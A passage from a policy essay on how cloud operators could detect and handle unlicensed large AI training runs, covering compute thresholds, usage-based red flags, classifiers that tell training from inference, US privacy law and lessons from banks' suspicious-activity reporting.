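| A licence number that matches the regulator's register for this company and this run | Everything. The officer closes the alert |
| A letter from the regulator stating that the run needs no licence | Everything, if the letter describes the same job and the officer confirms it with the regulator |
| A signed training plan with a total well below 10^25 FLOP | The size of the run, provided the plan fits the billing records |
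| Proof that the chatbot has many users | That some of the chips do inference, but not what the rest are doing |
| A lawyer's letter claiming an exemption | Nothing until the officer finds the exemption in the law |
| A second certificate from the same director | Nothing, because the first was wrong |

The director replies on day 28. She apologises for the certificate and explains that the company is adapting an existing model for its chatbot, which will take about 10^24 FLOP in total. This is plausible, and a run of that size would need no licence. But by day 28 the chips could have performed almost four times as many operations. Most of the chips may be serving the chatbot, or they may be running well below 40 per cent of their rated speed. The discrepancy therefore proves nothing, but it still needs an explanation.

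The officer offers her three ways to resolve it within three days. She can show how the chips are divided between the two jobs, get a letter from the regulator, or cut the rental to 1,000 chips. With 1,000 chips, the total would stay below 10^25 FLOP until the end of the contract, even if all of them were used for training. An honest customer might dislike all three options, but the first should be easy. On day 31 the director refuses them all, citing trade secrets.

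The officer reassesses the case with a company lawyer and a senior manager who has no sales responsibilities. They cannot prove that the run will exceed the threshold. But the customer signed a false certificate, gave a figure that doesn't fit its usage and turned down every chance to explain, so continuing would mean going ahead with an unexplained red flag. They suspend the service on day 32, with a day's notice so that the customer can save its work. By then, the officer estimates, the run has used at most about 44 per cent of the threshold.

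If the customer had admitted on day 21 that it was training a model above the threshold without a licence, the operator should have suspended the job immediately. The time left before the run reaches the threshold can justify hosting it during an inquiry only while the facts are in doubt, because a run of this kind needs a licence from the start.

Deciding what should happen to the half-trained model is harder. A customer that copies the model can finish training it elsewhere. But the model is the customer's property, and an operator that kept it on suspicion alone could seriously harm an innocent company. The operator here stores the files for thirty days and will restore the service if the customer produces one of the documents that would settle the matter. Unless its contract or a regulator's order says otherwise, it should probably also let the customer collect the files. A licensing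 law should settle this in advance, because an operator will have only a day or two to decide.

The operator's file should contain the support request, the officer's calculation, every question and answer, and the names of the people who decided. It should also record their reasons, including why they rejected the innocent explanation. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. That would be a sensible minimum here too, since investigators may not arrive until long after the customer has left.

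### Three ways to get it wrong

An operator can follow every step on paper and still fail, most easily by accepting a bare assurance. The account manager might have called the customer on day 20, heard that "it's all inference really", and closed the alert. Under BIS's procedure, a company may rely on what its customer says until there is a red flag. It must then verify the claim, and hearing the customer repeat it does not resolve the red flag. The law firm MassPoint describes a similar limit in BIS's guidance for banks, which may not rely on a customer's assurances about export compliance if they have reason to know the assurances are false.

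In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The chairman complained that, before the foundry rule of January 2025, front companies could "simply lie" to foundries. TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion. The letter does not establish what TSMC suspected at the time, so the case is better evidence of how much a customer can obtain by lying than of willful blindness.

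A second failure is closing alerts to meet a sales target. Suppose an operator has sixty open alerts and its sales director wants all sixty contracts renewed by Friday. A compliance analyst closes every alert in one afternoon with the note "customer confirmed". The operator would have been better off with no alerts, because its system now shows that it noticed sixty warning signs and investigated none. If two of those customers turn out to be unlicensed, an enforcer can argue that the operator consciously disregarded what it knew. Rushed closures are less likely if compliance staff report to someone outside sales and a second person reviews a sample of closed alerts.

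The opposite mistake is to cut off a lawful customer. Suppose a developer has a valid licence in its parent company's name. The operator searches the register only for the developer's own name, finds nothing and suspends the job the same day. If the mistake takes six days to fix, 4,000 idle chips at $3.50 per chip-hour cost about $2 million, and the developer loses six days of training time while its competitors continue. The operator could have avoided this by emailing the developer to ask for the licence number.

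BIS's procedure does little to discourage this last mistake. A company risks a penalty if it wrongly goes ahead, but loses only the business if it wrongly refuses. A customer may be able to sue for breach of contract, but operators usually write the contracts and can reserve a broad right to suspend. A licensing law could correct some of this imbalance by requiring operators to ask before they suspend a job, unless the customer has admitted the breach or is about to pass the threshold.

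### Telling the government

The operator in the example stopped the job but did not report the customer. An exporter with the same doubts could send its file to BIS and wait for an answer. But a cloud operator's file consists largely of customer records, which the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US privacy law, generally prohibits it from giving to the government voluntarily. The prohibition covers both the contents of a customer's files and account records, such as names and usage. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the prohibition creates a legal risk for companies even if they believe that a foreign adversary is exploiting their service.

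The Act has exceptions, but they don't fit this situation well. An operator may disclose records in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but a training run on day 31 will rarely be one. It may also disclose them with the customer's consent, which operators could write into their contracts, though a court might doubt that a general clause in the small print is enough. The government can compel disclosure with a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on what it wants, but it has to suspect the customer first. An operator can probably ask BIS a general question without identifying anyone, but it will get only a general answer.

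The Act restricts the disclosure of account records only to the government. An operator may therefore be able to warn a competitor about a suspicious customer even when it cannot warn the regulator, unless its contract or another privacy law forbids it. If it warns neither, the customer can move its half-trained model to another operator that is unaware of the red flags. Suspending the job protects the first operator from liability but may delay the training by only a few days.

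The House bill on voluntary reporting, U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), would remove part of this obstacle. Introduced on 30 June 2026 as H.R. 9546, it would amend current law to permit such reports, but only about customers associated with US adversaries. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, said in the announcement that the bill would "require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying who their users are, but that doesn't match the announcement's description of the reports as voluntary. The bill is not known to have advanced since its introduction.

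Even if the bill passed, it would not help with an American start-up that trained a model without a licence, because the start-up has no connection with an adversary. It would also allow an operator that suspected a Chinese customer to suspend the job and say nothing, though the operator could no longer cite the privacy rules as its reason for staying silent.

A US licensing law would therefore need its own exception to the Stored Communications Act, particularly if it copied the EU's duty to notify the authorities. The exception could be narrow, because a regulator can check its list of licences with the customer's name, total chip-hours and answers to the operator's questions, and does not need the training data or the model.

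## Deciding which usage patterns count as red flags

The compliance officer in the last example was lucky that the customer's engineer mentioned "the training run" to the support desk. Most customers with something to hide will be more careful, so a licensing law would also need red flags based on what operators can measure. Operators can estimate how much computing power a customer has used, and researchers are getting better at telling training from inference. But no measurement shows whether a customer has a licence, so most usage patterns are better treated as reasons to ask a question than as grounds for suspicion.

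### What an operator can see without reading customer data

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) describe what cloud operators already know about their customers' workloads. They studied the privacy policies of large and small operators and interviewed six of them. Operators collect most of this workload telemetry for ordinary business reasons, such as billing customers and finding faulty machines.

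| Data | Examples | Do operators collect it? | Can a customer falsify or distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, bank card, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, but probably at a cost in speed |
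| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The order shows how closely the customer wants its chips connected. Chips that train a large model together exchange results constantly, so they need fast links. A map of the network shows which machines could have worked on the same job, and the traffic between them can be used to identify those that probably did.

Traffic in and out of the data centre can also help identify training. A chatbot exchanges messages with its users all day, while a large training run needs little contact with the internet. Training jobs also save copies of the partly trained model at intervals, which an operator that charges for storage may notice as regular bursts of very large files. Payment records don't describe the job, but they can show that one company is paying for several accounts.

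Detailed measurements can reveal something about a customer's data even if nobody reads the data. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted contracts to state clearly which measurements an operator collects and how it uses them.

### How large a customer at the threshold would be

The simplest way for an operator to estimate how much computation a customer has used is to multiply the chips' peak speed by the hours of use and by the share of that speed the customer is likely to achieve. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". The result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have divided the chips between several jobs.

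An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The table uses the same invented price as the earlier calculations, $3.50 per chip-hour.

| | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7 million | 70 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| H100s needed to finish in a year | 800 | 8,000 |
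| Cost at $3.50 per chip-hour | $25 million | $246 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $14 million | $140 million |
| Power during a 90-day run, with cooling | 4 to 5 megawatts | 40 to 50 megawatts |

An operator could hardly overlook the larger customer. That customer would need tens of thousands of connected chips in one place and enough electricity for a small town, and its contract would be valuable enough that someone senior would have to approve it.

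The smaller customer would be obvious to a small operator but less obvious to a very large one. A company with 150,000 chips would be renting about 2 per cent of them to that customer, possibly through a routine sale. A rental of 800 chips for a year would attract even less attention, though it would allow the same amount of training. In either case, the billing system would hold the total, and an automatic alert at 5 million chip-hours would cost almost nothing to set up. The operator could not plausibly claim that it had no way of knowing how much computing power it had sold.

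However, an operator could reasonably be unsure which side of the threshold a run was on. The 4,000 chips in the opening case pass 10^25 FLOP in ninety days only if they average more than about 33 per cent of their peak speed. H100s can also work about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for training. An operator that assumed the usual 16-bit numbers would then underestimate the run's compute by about half.

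Even specialists can get the estimate wrong. Heim and colleagues wrote that a 10^26 run would take around 60,000 H100s for ninety days at 34 per cent of peak speed, but the 989 trillion figure gives about 38,000. A licensing law should therefore prescribe the formula, including each chip type's peak speed and the percentage of that speed to assume. Then all operators would at least send their questions at the same point.

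### Telling training from inference

How busy a chip is does not show what it is doing. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, which documents a tool for monitoring computing clusters, puts "DL training or large-scale inference" in a single class, because both keep the same parts of the chip busy. (DL stands for deep learning, the method behind today's AI models.)

Timing is more revealing. A training step begins like inference, with the model processing some data. The chip then works backwards through the model to calculate how each of the model's numbers should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first pass, and updates them. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to stop and exchange results at every step, roughly once a second. Power draw falls during the exchange and rises again when the next step begins.

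Earlier classifiers had done well in the laboratory. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites one that was 95 per cent accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, where hardware and software vary much more. They also thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be far too high if an operator had to report customers based on the classifier's results.

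Three studies tested more directly whether training can be distinguished from inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors and counters built into the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter could detect training anywhere in a data centre.

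| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Current to one chip, 10 million times a second | Power to the whole site, 20 times a second |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips together | 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip | Simulated five-minute power traces |
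| Result when nobody hides the training | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work mistaken for training | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Main limit | No large clusters | One chip, and the probe needs physical access | No measurements from a real data centre |

Rahman and Tajdari's method is the easiest for an operator to adopt, because the chip already provides the readings and collecting them does not noticeably slow the customer's work. They covered 162 kinds of work, including scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with at least 99 per cent accuracy when they trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth.

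But the readings must be trustworthy. Customers who rent very many machines often control their operating systems, so an operator may need the customer's cooperation, or a separate management system, to collect the readings at all.

A power meter avoids that difficulty because a cloud operator controls its own electricity supply. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that records one average every few minutes would miss the rhythm of training. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and did not check it against real power data. Their detection rate therefore shows that the method could work, but a real data centre might produce many more false alarms.

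They also list innocent sources of false alarms. Batch inference, in which a model processes many documents with no user waiting, can repeat in a regular cycle much like training. So can some non-AI work and the chips' power management. If one in every hundred five-minute readings gave a false alarm, a site doing no large-scale training would have almost three a day. Combining readings over a whole day reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, so a red flag should require a lasting pattern rather than a single reading.

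All three studies included customers or operators who tried to disguise training. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguises it had not seen before. Gargiulo and Kulp detected their hardest disguise 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent of the time after adding a rule designed to catch it. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of runs.

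Disguising training is expensive, however. The last method took 93 per cent more computing power to produce an equally good model, at least in a small experiment. A cloud customer would pay for the extra chip-hours, so the disguise would almost double its bill, which is the record the customer can least easily distort.

Detecting training does not show how large the run is. A customer may lawfully adapt an existing model on a few hundred chips while using the rest of its cluster to answer users' questions, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter would pick up such smaller runs. An operator would need billing records and data on traffic between machines to estimate how many chips were working on the same job.

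Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their designs converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model produces large numbers of answers and then learns from the ones that score well. An operator watching the chips that produce the answers would see something close to ordinary inference. The three studies mostly tested more conventional training, so the accuracy they reported may not carry over to developers who use reinforcement learning heavily.

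### Where to put the compute threshold

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would flag few customers but could miss many powerful models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid improvements in algorithms.

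If one of these models had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP on rented H100s, the operator would have supplied about 16,000 chips for ninety days and charged more than $120 million. It could have correctly concluded that the job was training and still had no reason to question it, because a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not have required a licence.

The disclosure leaves open whether some leading models exceed the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. A reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore catch the most expensive models while missing capable cheaper ones.

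Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large AI developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that 10^26 alone could miss some capable models. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation somewhat more credible, although a company with a large compliance department can bear new rules more easily than a start-up.

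Under the restriction to large developers, a shell company created for one training run might not be covered unless the legal test included who controlled it. If the test did include control, the operator would have to find out who owned the customer before it knew whether the threshold applied.

A lower threshold would also require operators to question more customers. King puts sales from 2022 to 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 600 simultaneous ninety-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 6,000 runs of 10^25. The actual number of runs must be far lower, since many of those chips do other work, but a tenfold cut in the threshold could still add many customers with no connection to frontier AI.

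Regulators could try to measure the model's abilities instead. Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pretraining loss is an incomplete guide to ability. Radar Digital notes that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. An operator cannot see the loss or the index, so a law that relied on them would have the same weakness as one based on predicted harm.

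The best compromise may be to set different thresholds for asking about a licence and for requiring one. The rules could make operators ask about a licence whenever a customer reached 10^25 FLOP, and leave the regulator to decide which of those runs needed one, using evidence about the model that only the developer has. The regulator would send a customer with a harmless project a letter saying that the project needed no licence. The operator would check the letter and ask nothing further about the model.

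### How two American drafts treated large customers

The US Commerce Department's proposed cloud rule of January 2024 would have made operators report some training runs by foreign customers, including rentals that did not start as such runs but later became them. Operators would have had 15 days to file a report giving the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates.

The proposal left the technical definition of covered models to later notices. Commerce also asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training one. Like the presumption borrowed from chip foundries, this one would substitute for proof that a job is training. One flag could be that a classifier had labelled the job as training for several weeks. But the flags should not create a presumption that the customer lacks a licence, because a licensed developer's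 run would look exactly the same.

Commerce never published an official list and is not known to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order behind the training report, but the identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order, so Commerce could still revive them.

California came closer to imposing duties on operators. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, along with some adapted versions of them. When a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator of a computing cluster would have had to:

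- identify the customer, its means of payment and its business purpose;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- check the information again before each further use of that size;
- keep records of the internet addresses from which the customer managed its work, and when;
- retain its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

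These duties began with the customer's size, so an operator would not have needed a suspicion before asking its first questions.

The bill's measurements were less successful because it did not state how quickly the customer had to be able to train the model. The 4,000 chips in the opening case would need about two years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so it is unclear whether they were "sufficient". A law should specify a period, such as ninety days or the length of the contract.

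The bill's definition of a computing cluster caused a bigger problem. It required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at the usual precision, or 50,000 if 8-bit operations count. But 32,500 H100s are enough to train a model using 10^26 operations in ninety days. An operator could therefore have hosted the training of a model covered by the bill on a cluster that didn't meet the definition.

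In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure has strengthened that objection to using a 10^26 threshold. SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, places safety duties on developers and has no equivalent checks for cloud operators.

### Which patterns should count

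The table lists the patterns an operator is most likely to notice and how strongly each one indicates that a job is training, that it is large enough to need a licence, and that the customer does not have one.

| Pattern | What it shows | Innocent explanations | Should it count as a red flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has enough chips for long enough to exceed the threshold | A run of that size is possible | A popular chatbot, scientific computing, many small projects or a licensed run | Never by itself, but the operator should ask about a licence |
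| Usage contradicts a specific declared purpose | The declaration was false or is out of date | A change of plan, or a second team using the account | Alone |
| The customer refuses to show a licence or explain why it needs none | It may not have one | Misplaced secrecy, or a dispute about what the law requires | Alone, after a reasonable deadline |
| Linked accounts add up to one large run | The total may exceed the threshold although no single account does | Subsidiaries or university departments with separate projects | Alone if the chips are working on one job, otherwise only in combination |
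| A classifier labels the job as training for days | The job is probably training, but may be small or licensed | Adapting an existing model, or batch inference | Only in combination |
| The chips form one closely connected cluster | The cluster is suitable for large-scale training | Inference with a very large model, or weather simulation | Only in combination |
| The load is the same day and night, with little outside traffic | The customer is probably not serving live users | Batch inference or a long simulation | Only in combination |
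| The customer saves very large files at regular intervals | These may be copies of a half-trained model | Backups, or saved stages of a simulation | Only in combination |
| Usage stops just below the threshold | The customer may be avoiding the licence requirement | A spent budget, or a run deliberately kept within the law | Only in combination |
| The customer uses confidential computing | It wants to protect its data | Medical privacy, bank security or fear of theft | Never |
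| The customer copies out large files when the contract ends | It is taking its work away | Every departing customer does this | Never |

Large scale should not count as a red flag, because that would make every successful AI company a suspect. An operator must stop or consult the government if a red flag is unresolved, but a large order only requires it to ask whether the customer has a licence. A licensed customer can answer in five minutes, and a valid licence number resolves the question.

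A contradiction is stronger evidence because the customer itself made the claim that proved wrong. But the claim must be specific enough to contradict. Any usage pattern is consistent with "research and product development", so an operator that accepts such a phrase loses one of its best red flags. Heim and colleagues proposed that operators collect declarations from customers with very large clusters, compare them with an automatic classification of the work, and investigate further when the classifier is unsure.

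The contradiction must also suggest possible unlicensed training. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 chips for a chatbot and uses 400 of them to adapt the model to new languages. Even if those 400 chips trained without a break for ninety days, they would perform only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eighth of a 10^25 threshold. The operator might ask the customer to correct its declaration but would have no reason to suspect unlicensed training. If all 4,000 chips had instead exchanged almost no data with the outside world for three weeks, the operator would have good reason to ask what they were doing, because a chatbot serving users would exchange data with them.

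Refusing to show a licence is the only pattern in the table that bears directly on whether the customer has one. A late reply is weaker evidence than a refusal, because the customer may just be slow.

Linked accounts need more care. If four companies with the same director each rent 1,000 chips, together they could exceed 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, but their businesses may be unrelated. Constant traffic between their chips is much better evidence of a single training run, because separate businesses seldom need to exchange results every second. Customers can also divide work between operators to stay below a threshold, which is one reason Heim and colleagues recommend tracking how fast a customer is computing as well as its total computation.

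The weaker patterns are easy to count twice. A steady load, regular saved files and a classifier's result may all be effects of the same training run, so together they show little more than that the job is probably training, and they do not show whether it is licensed. A useful combination must also include evidence of the job's size and some reason to doubt the customer's permission. For example, an operator might have a bill for 8 million chip-hours, a month of readings that indicate training, and a customer whose name is missing from the licence register. Each has a plausible innocent explanation, but an operator with all three should make inquiries immediately.

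The law should also set how sensitive a classifier must be. Rahman and Tajdari note that their classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for raising an alert. They expect regulators to prefer a low threshold that catches nearly every training run, and operators to prefer a high one that avoids flagging legitimate customers. An operator that could choose freely might set the threshold so high that it almost never had a red flag to investigate.

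In the opening case, the order came to 8.64 million chip-hours, which was reason enough for the operator to ask about a licence before switching on any chips, without needing a classifier. If the customer had claimed not to need a licence because it was running a chatbot, the operator could have tested that claim within the first few weeks by measuring traffic and power.

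## Checking red flags for false alarms and unfairness

An honest customer's account of its work will sometimes not match its traffic and power readings. Unlicensed training is also probably rare, so a flag that does well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. A regulator should find out how often a flag is wrong before making operators liable for ignoring it.

### Why an accurate flag is usually wrong

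Suppose the operators in one country have 10,000 large customers, and 5 of them are training without a licence they need. A proposed red flag picks out 90 per cent of these violators and 2 per cent of the other customers. On average it catches 4.5 of the 5 violators, but it also flags about 200 of the 9,995 others, so only about 2 per cent of the customers it flags are violators. These numbers are invented, but the assumed false-alarm rate of 2 per cent is slightly lower than that of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training.

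The flag is still useful evidence. It is 45 times as common among violators as among innocent customers (90 divided by 2), so an alert multiplies the odds of a violation by 45, from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 45. Each additional flag of the same quality would multiply the odds by 45 again, provided the flags are independent. Independence here means that an innocent customer who sets off one flag is no more likely than other innocent customers to set off the next, and that the same holds among violators.

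| Flags required | Violators caught, of 5 | Innocent customers caught, of 9,995 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 (90%) | 200 | 2% |
| Two, independent | 4.05 (81%) | 4 | 50% |
| Three, independent | 3.6 (73%) | 0.08 | 98% |
| Two, overlapping | 4.05 (81%) | 100 | 4% |
| Three, overlapping | 3.6 (73%) | 50 | 7% |

The last two rows assume that half of the innocent customers that set off one flag also set off the next. This is closer to what an operator should expect, because one licensed training run can produce a steady load, regular saved files and a classifier alert all at once. Requiring three overlapping flags cuts false alarms from 200 to 50, but 93 per cent of the remaining alerts are still false, and about a quarter of violators go undetected.

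Evidence about something other than the workload helps much more. Suppose the operator emails all 204 flagged customers to ask for a licence number or an explanation, and that 95 per cent of the innocent ones reply satisfactorily within a week but none of the violators can. About 10 innocent customers and 4.5 violators remain, so the chance that any one of them is unlicensed rises to 31 per cent. If a reminder clears nine of the ten innocent customers, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

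### What an ignored alert proves

An operator that knows only that one such flag went off is not aware of a high probability that the customer is unlicensed. Two overlapping flags don't change that. Two independent flags raise the chance to about even, which is roughly the "more likely than not" standard that BIS proposed in 2004 and later dropped. An even chance is hard to describe as a high probability. The operator has stronger grounds for inferring a high probability when a customer sets off a flag and then twice fails to answer a simple question.

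A duty to inquire can begin much earlier. In the example of an operator's incentives above, a full check was worth its cost once the chance of a missing licence exceeded 1 per cent, and an alert raises that chance from 0.05 per cent to 2.2 per cent. But at $0.2 million each, full checks on all 204 flagged customers would cost $41 million, or about $9 million for each violator found. It makes more sense to send the email first and run full checks only on customers who cannot answer it.

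Hindsight will make an alert look like stronger evidence in court than it was. Four or five of the five violators will have set off the flag, so nearly every case that reaches a jury will include an alert that somebody closed. The jurors won't see the 200 identical alerts about innocent customers unless the operator's lawyer produces them. Compliance staff may also misread "90 per cent detection" as a 90 per cent chance of guilt, which matters because the Global-Tech test depends on what they believed. Regulators could help by publishing the share of alerts that turn out to be right.

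### Trying out a flag first

A regulator could have operators run a new flag silently for a few months, with no duty attached to its alerts, on customers whose licences or exemptions the regulator has already confirmed. If there are 1,000 such customers and the flag picks out 20 of them, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 1 and 3 per cent. The rate may be much higher for some types of customer. If 12 of the 20 were among the 50 universities in the group, the flag was wrong for 24 per cent of the universities and less than 1 per cent of the other customers.

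Measuring detection is harder, because nobody has a set of known violators to test on. Licensed developers could stage runs under false descriptions and disguise some of them. If a flag catches 27 of 30 staged runs, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 per cent. Real evaders may also use disguises that the testers didn't think of.

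Operators should record which flags go off together to see how much they overlap. Once a flag is in use, they should also ask a small random sample of customers that set off no flags about their licence. Otherwise they will never learn what the flag misses, and whichever group they question most will always appear to contain the most violators.

### What banks' reports show

Banks have been reporting suspicious customers for decades, so they offer the best evidence of what happens when the law requires companies to act on warning signs. Most alerts never lead to a report. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 of them and reported 9. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 larger banks by their lobby group, counted about 16 million alerts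 and 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement asked about a median of 4 per cent of the reports. If that rate held for all 19, investigators asked about roughly one alert in 600.

These figures only approximate false-alarm rates, because a bank may wrongly dismiss an alert and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. US banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. Only 11.7 per cent of the investigations opened that year by the criminal branch of the US tax agency began with a filing from a bank or other business, but in 88.6 per cent the main subject already appeared in at least one filing. In GAO's survey of staff at six federal agencies, more than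 72 per cent had used the reports.

Bank reports seldom start a case but often help with one. This help is less useful to a regulator of AI training, because a report that helps three years later comes too late to stop a ninety-day training run.

In the Netherlands, a business must report some transactions because they exceed a fixed amount and others because its staff suspect a crime. The *2025 Annual review* (2026) of FIU-the Netherlands, the agency that receives the reports, attributes 60 per cent of more than 3 million reports to fixed triggers. These made up only about 13 per cent of the 92,043 transactions that the agency declared suspicious. The agency was therefore roughly ten times as likely to take up a report based on suspicion as one based on a fixed trigger, although some of the 92,043 transactions may date from earlier years.

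The reports that American banks must file for cash transactions above $10,000 have a similar record. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites GAO's finding that law enforcement accessed about 5.4 per cent of those filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to $72,880 by 2023. A threshold in FLOP could likewise cover more ordinary customers over time as chips get cheaper. Both sets of figures support treating a customer's size as a reason to ask about its licence, but not as a reason to report the customer.

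### Crying wolf

Banks have a good reason to file reports that are of little use to investigators. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built the first formal model of this problem. In the model, a bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report money laundering. When the fine is too high, the bank also reports transactions it finds only slightly suspicious, and the government can no longer tell which reports matter.

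The 10,000 cloud accounts show how this could happen. Suppose an operator can protect itself legally by reporting a customer, and each report costs $2,000, well within the $300 to $18,000 spent by the banks GAO examined. If the expected penalty for not reporting a violator is $1 million, reporting a flagged customer saves the operator an average of about $22,000 in penalties, while reporting an unflagged one saves about $50. Operators therefore report only the 204 flagged customers. If the expected penalty is $50 million, even unflagged customers are worth reporting, although each has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being unlicensed. The regulator then receives 10,000 reports, one for every customer.

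In the earlier example, the same $50 million penalty was enough to make operators check their customers. Whether a heavy penalty helps or backfires therefore depends on what the operator has to do to avoid it. A licensing law could accept reports only about customers whose red flags remain unresolved after an inquiry, and give no protection to an operator that reports a customer without inquiring first.

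Events in the Netherlands fit the model. ING settled a money-laundering case in 2018 and ABN AMRO did so in 2021, each for hundreds of millions of euros, and the central bank was strict with the other banks. Banks' reports rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), the full report by the national auditor, Algemene Rekenkamer, acknowledges that banks may have become better at spotting unusual transactions, but also suggests that they check excessively and put quantity over quality. Two ministers have called the whole approach "doorgeslagen", or overdone.

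Italian evidence points the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after official inspections. Banks filed more reports because of the inspections, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Perhaps this is because inspectors can criticise a bank for bad reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for missing reports does not penalise bad ones.

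Germany's record is harder to interpret. Reports rose by about 41 per cent in 2025, to 374,693, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), and about 96 per cent of the outcomes that prosecutors sent back were discontinued proceedings. The German FIU says its information often helps to investigate the underlying crime even if the laundering case ends. It attributes the rise mainly to newly regulated firms and expanding businesses, so the increase is weak evidence for or against Takáts's theory.

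Poor feedback makes the problem worse. The American Bankers Association complains that banks typically hear nothing after they file a report, so they cannot learn which of their flags work. In Adams & Reese's *SAR quality over quantity*, a lawyer recalls that many reports described unusual but lawful conduct and left out details investigators needed. US regulators have started to respond. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed focusing on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

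### Customers who lose service

A bank can also avoid trouble by refusing a whole class of customers, a practice known as de-risking. The 11 banks that GAO studied generally did not pass their compliance costs directly on to customers, but they limited access to some higher-risk products and services to keep those costs down.

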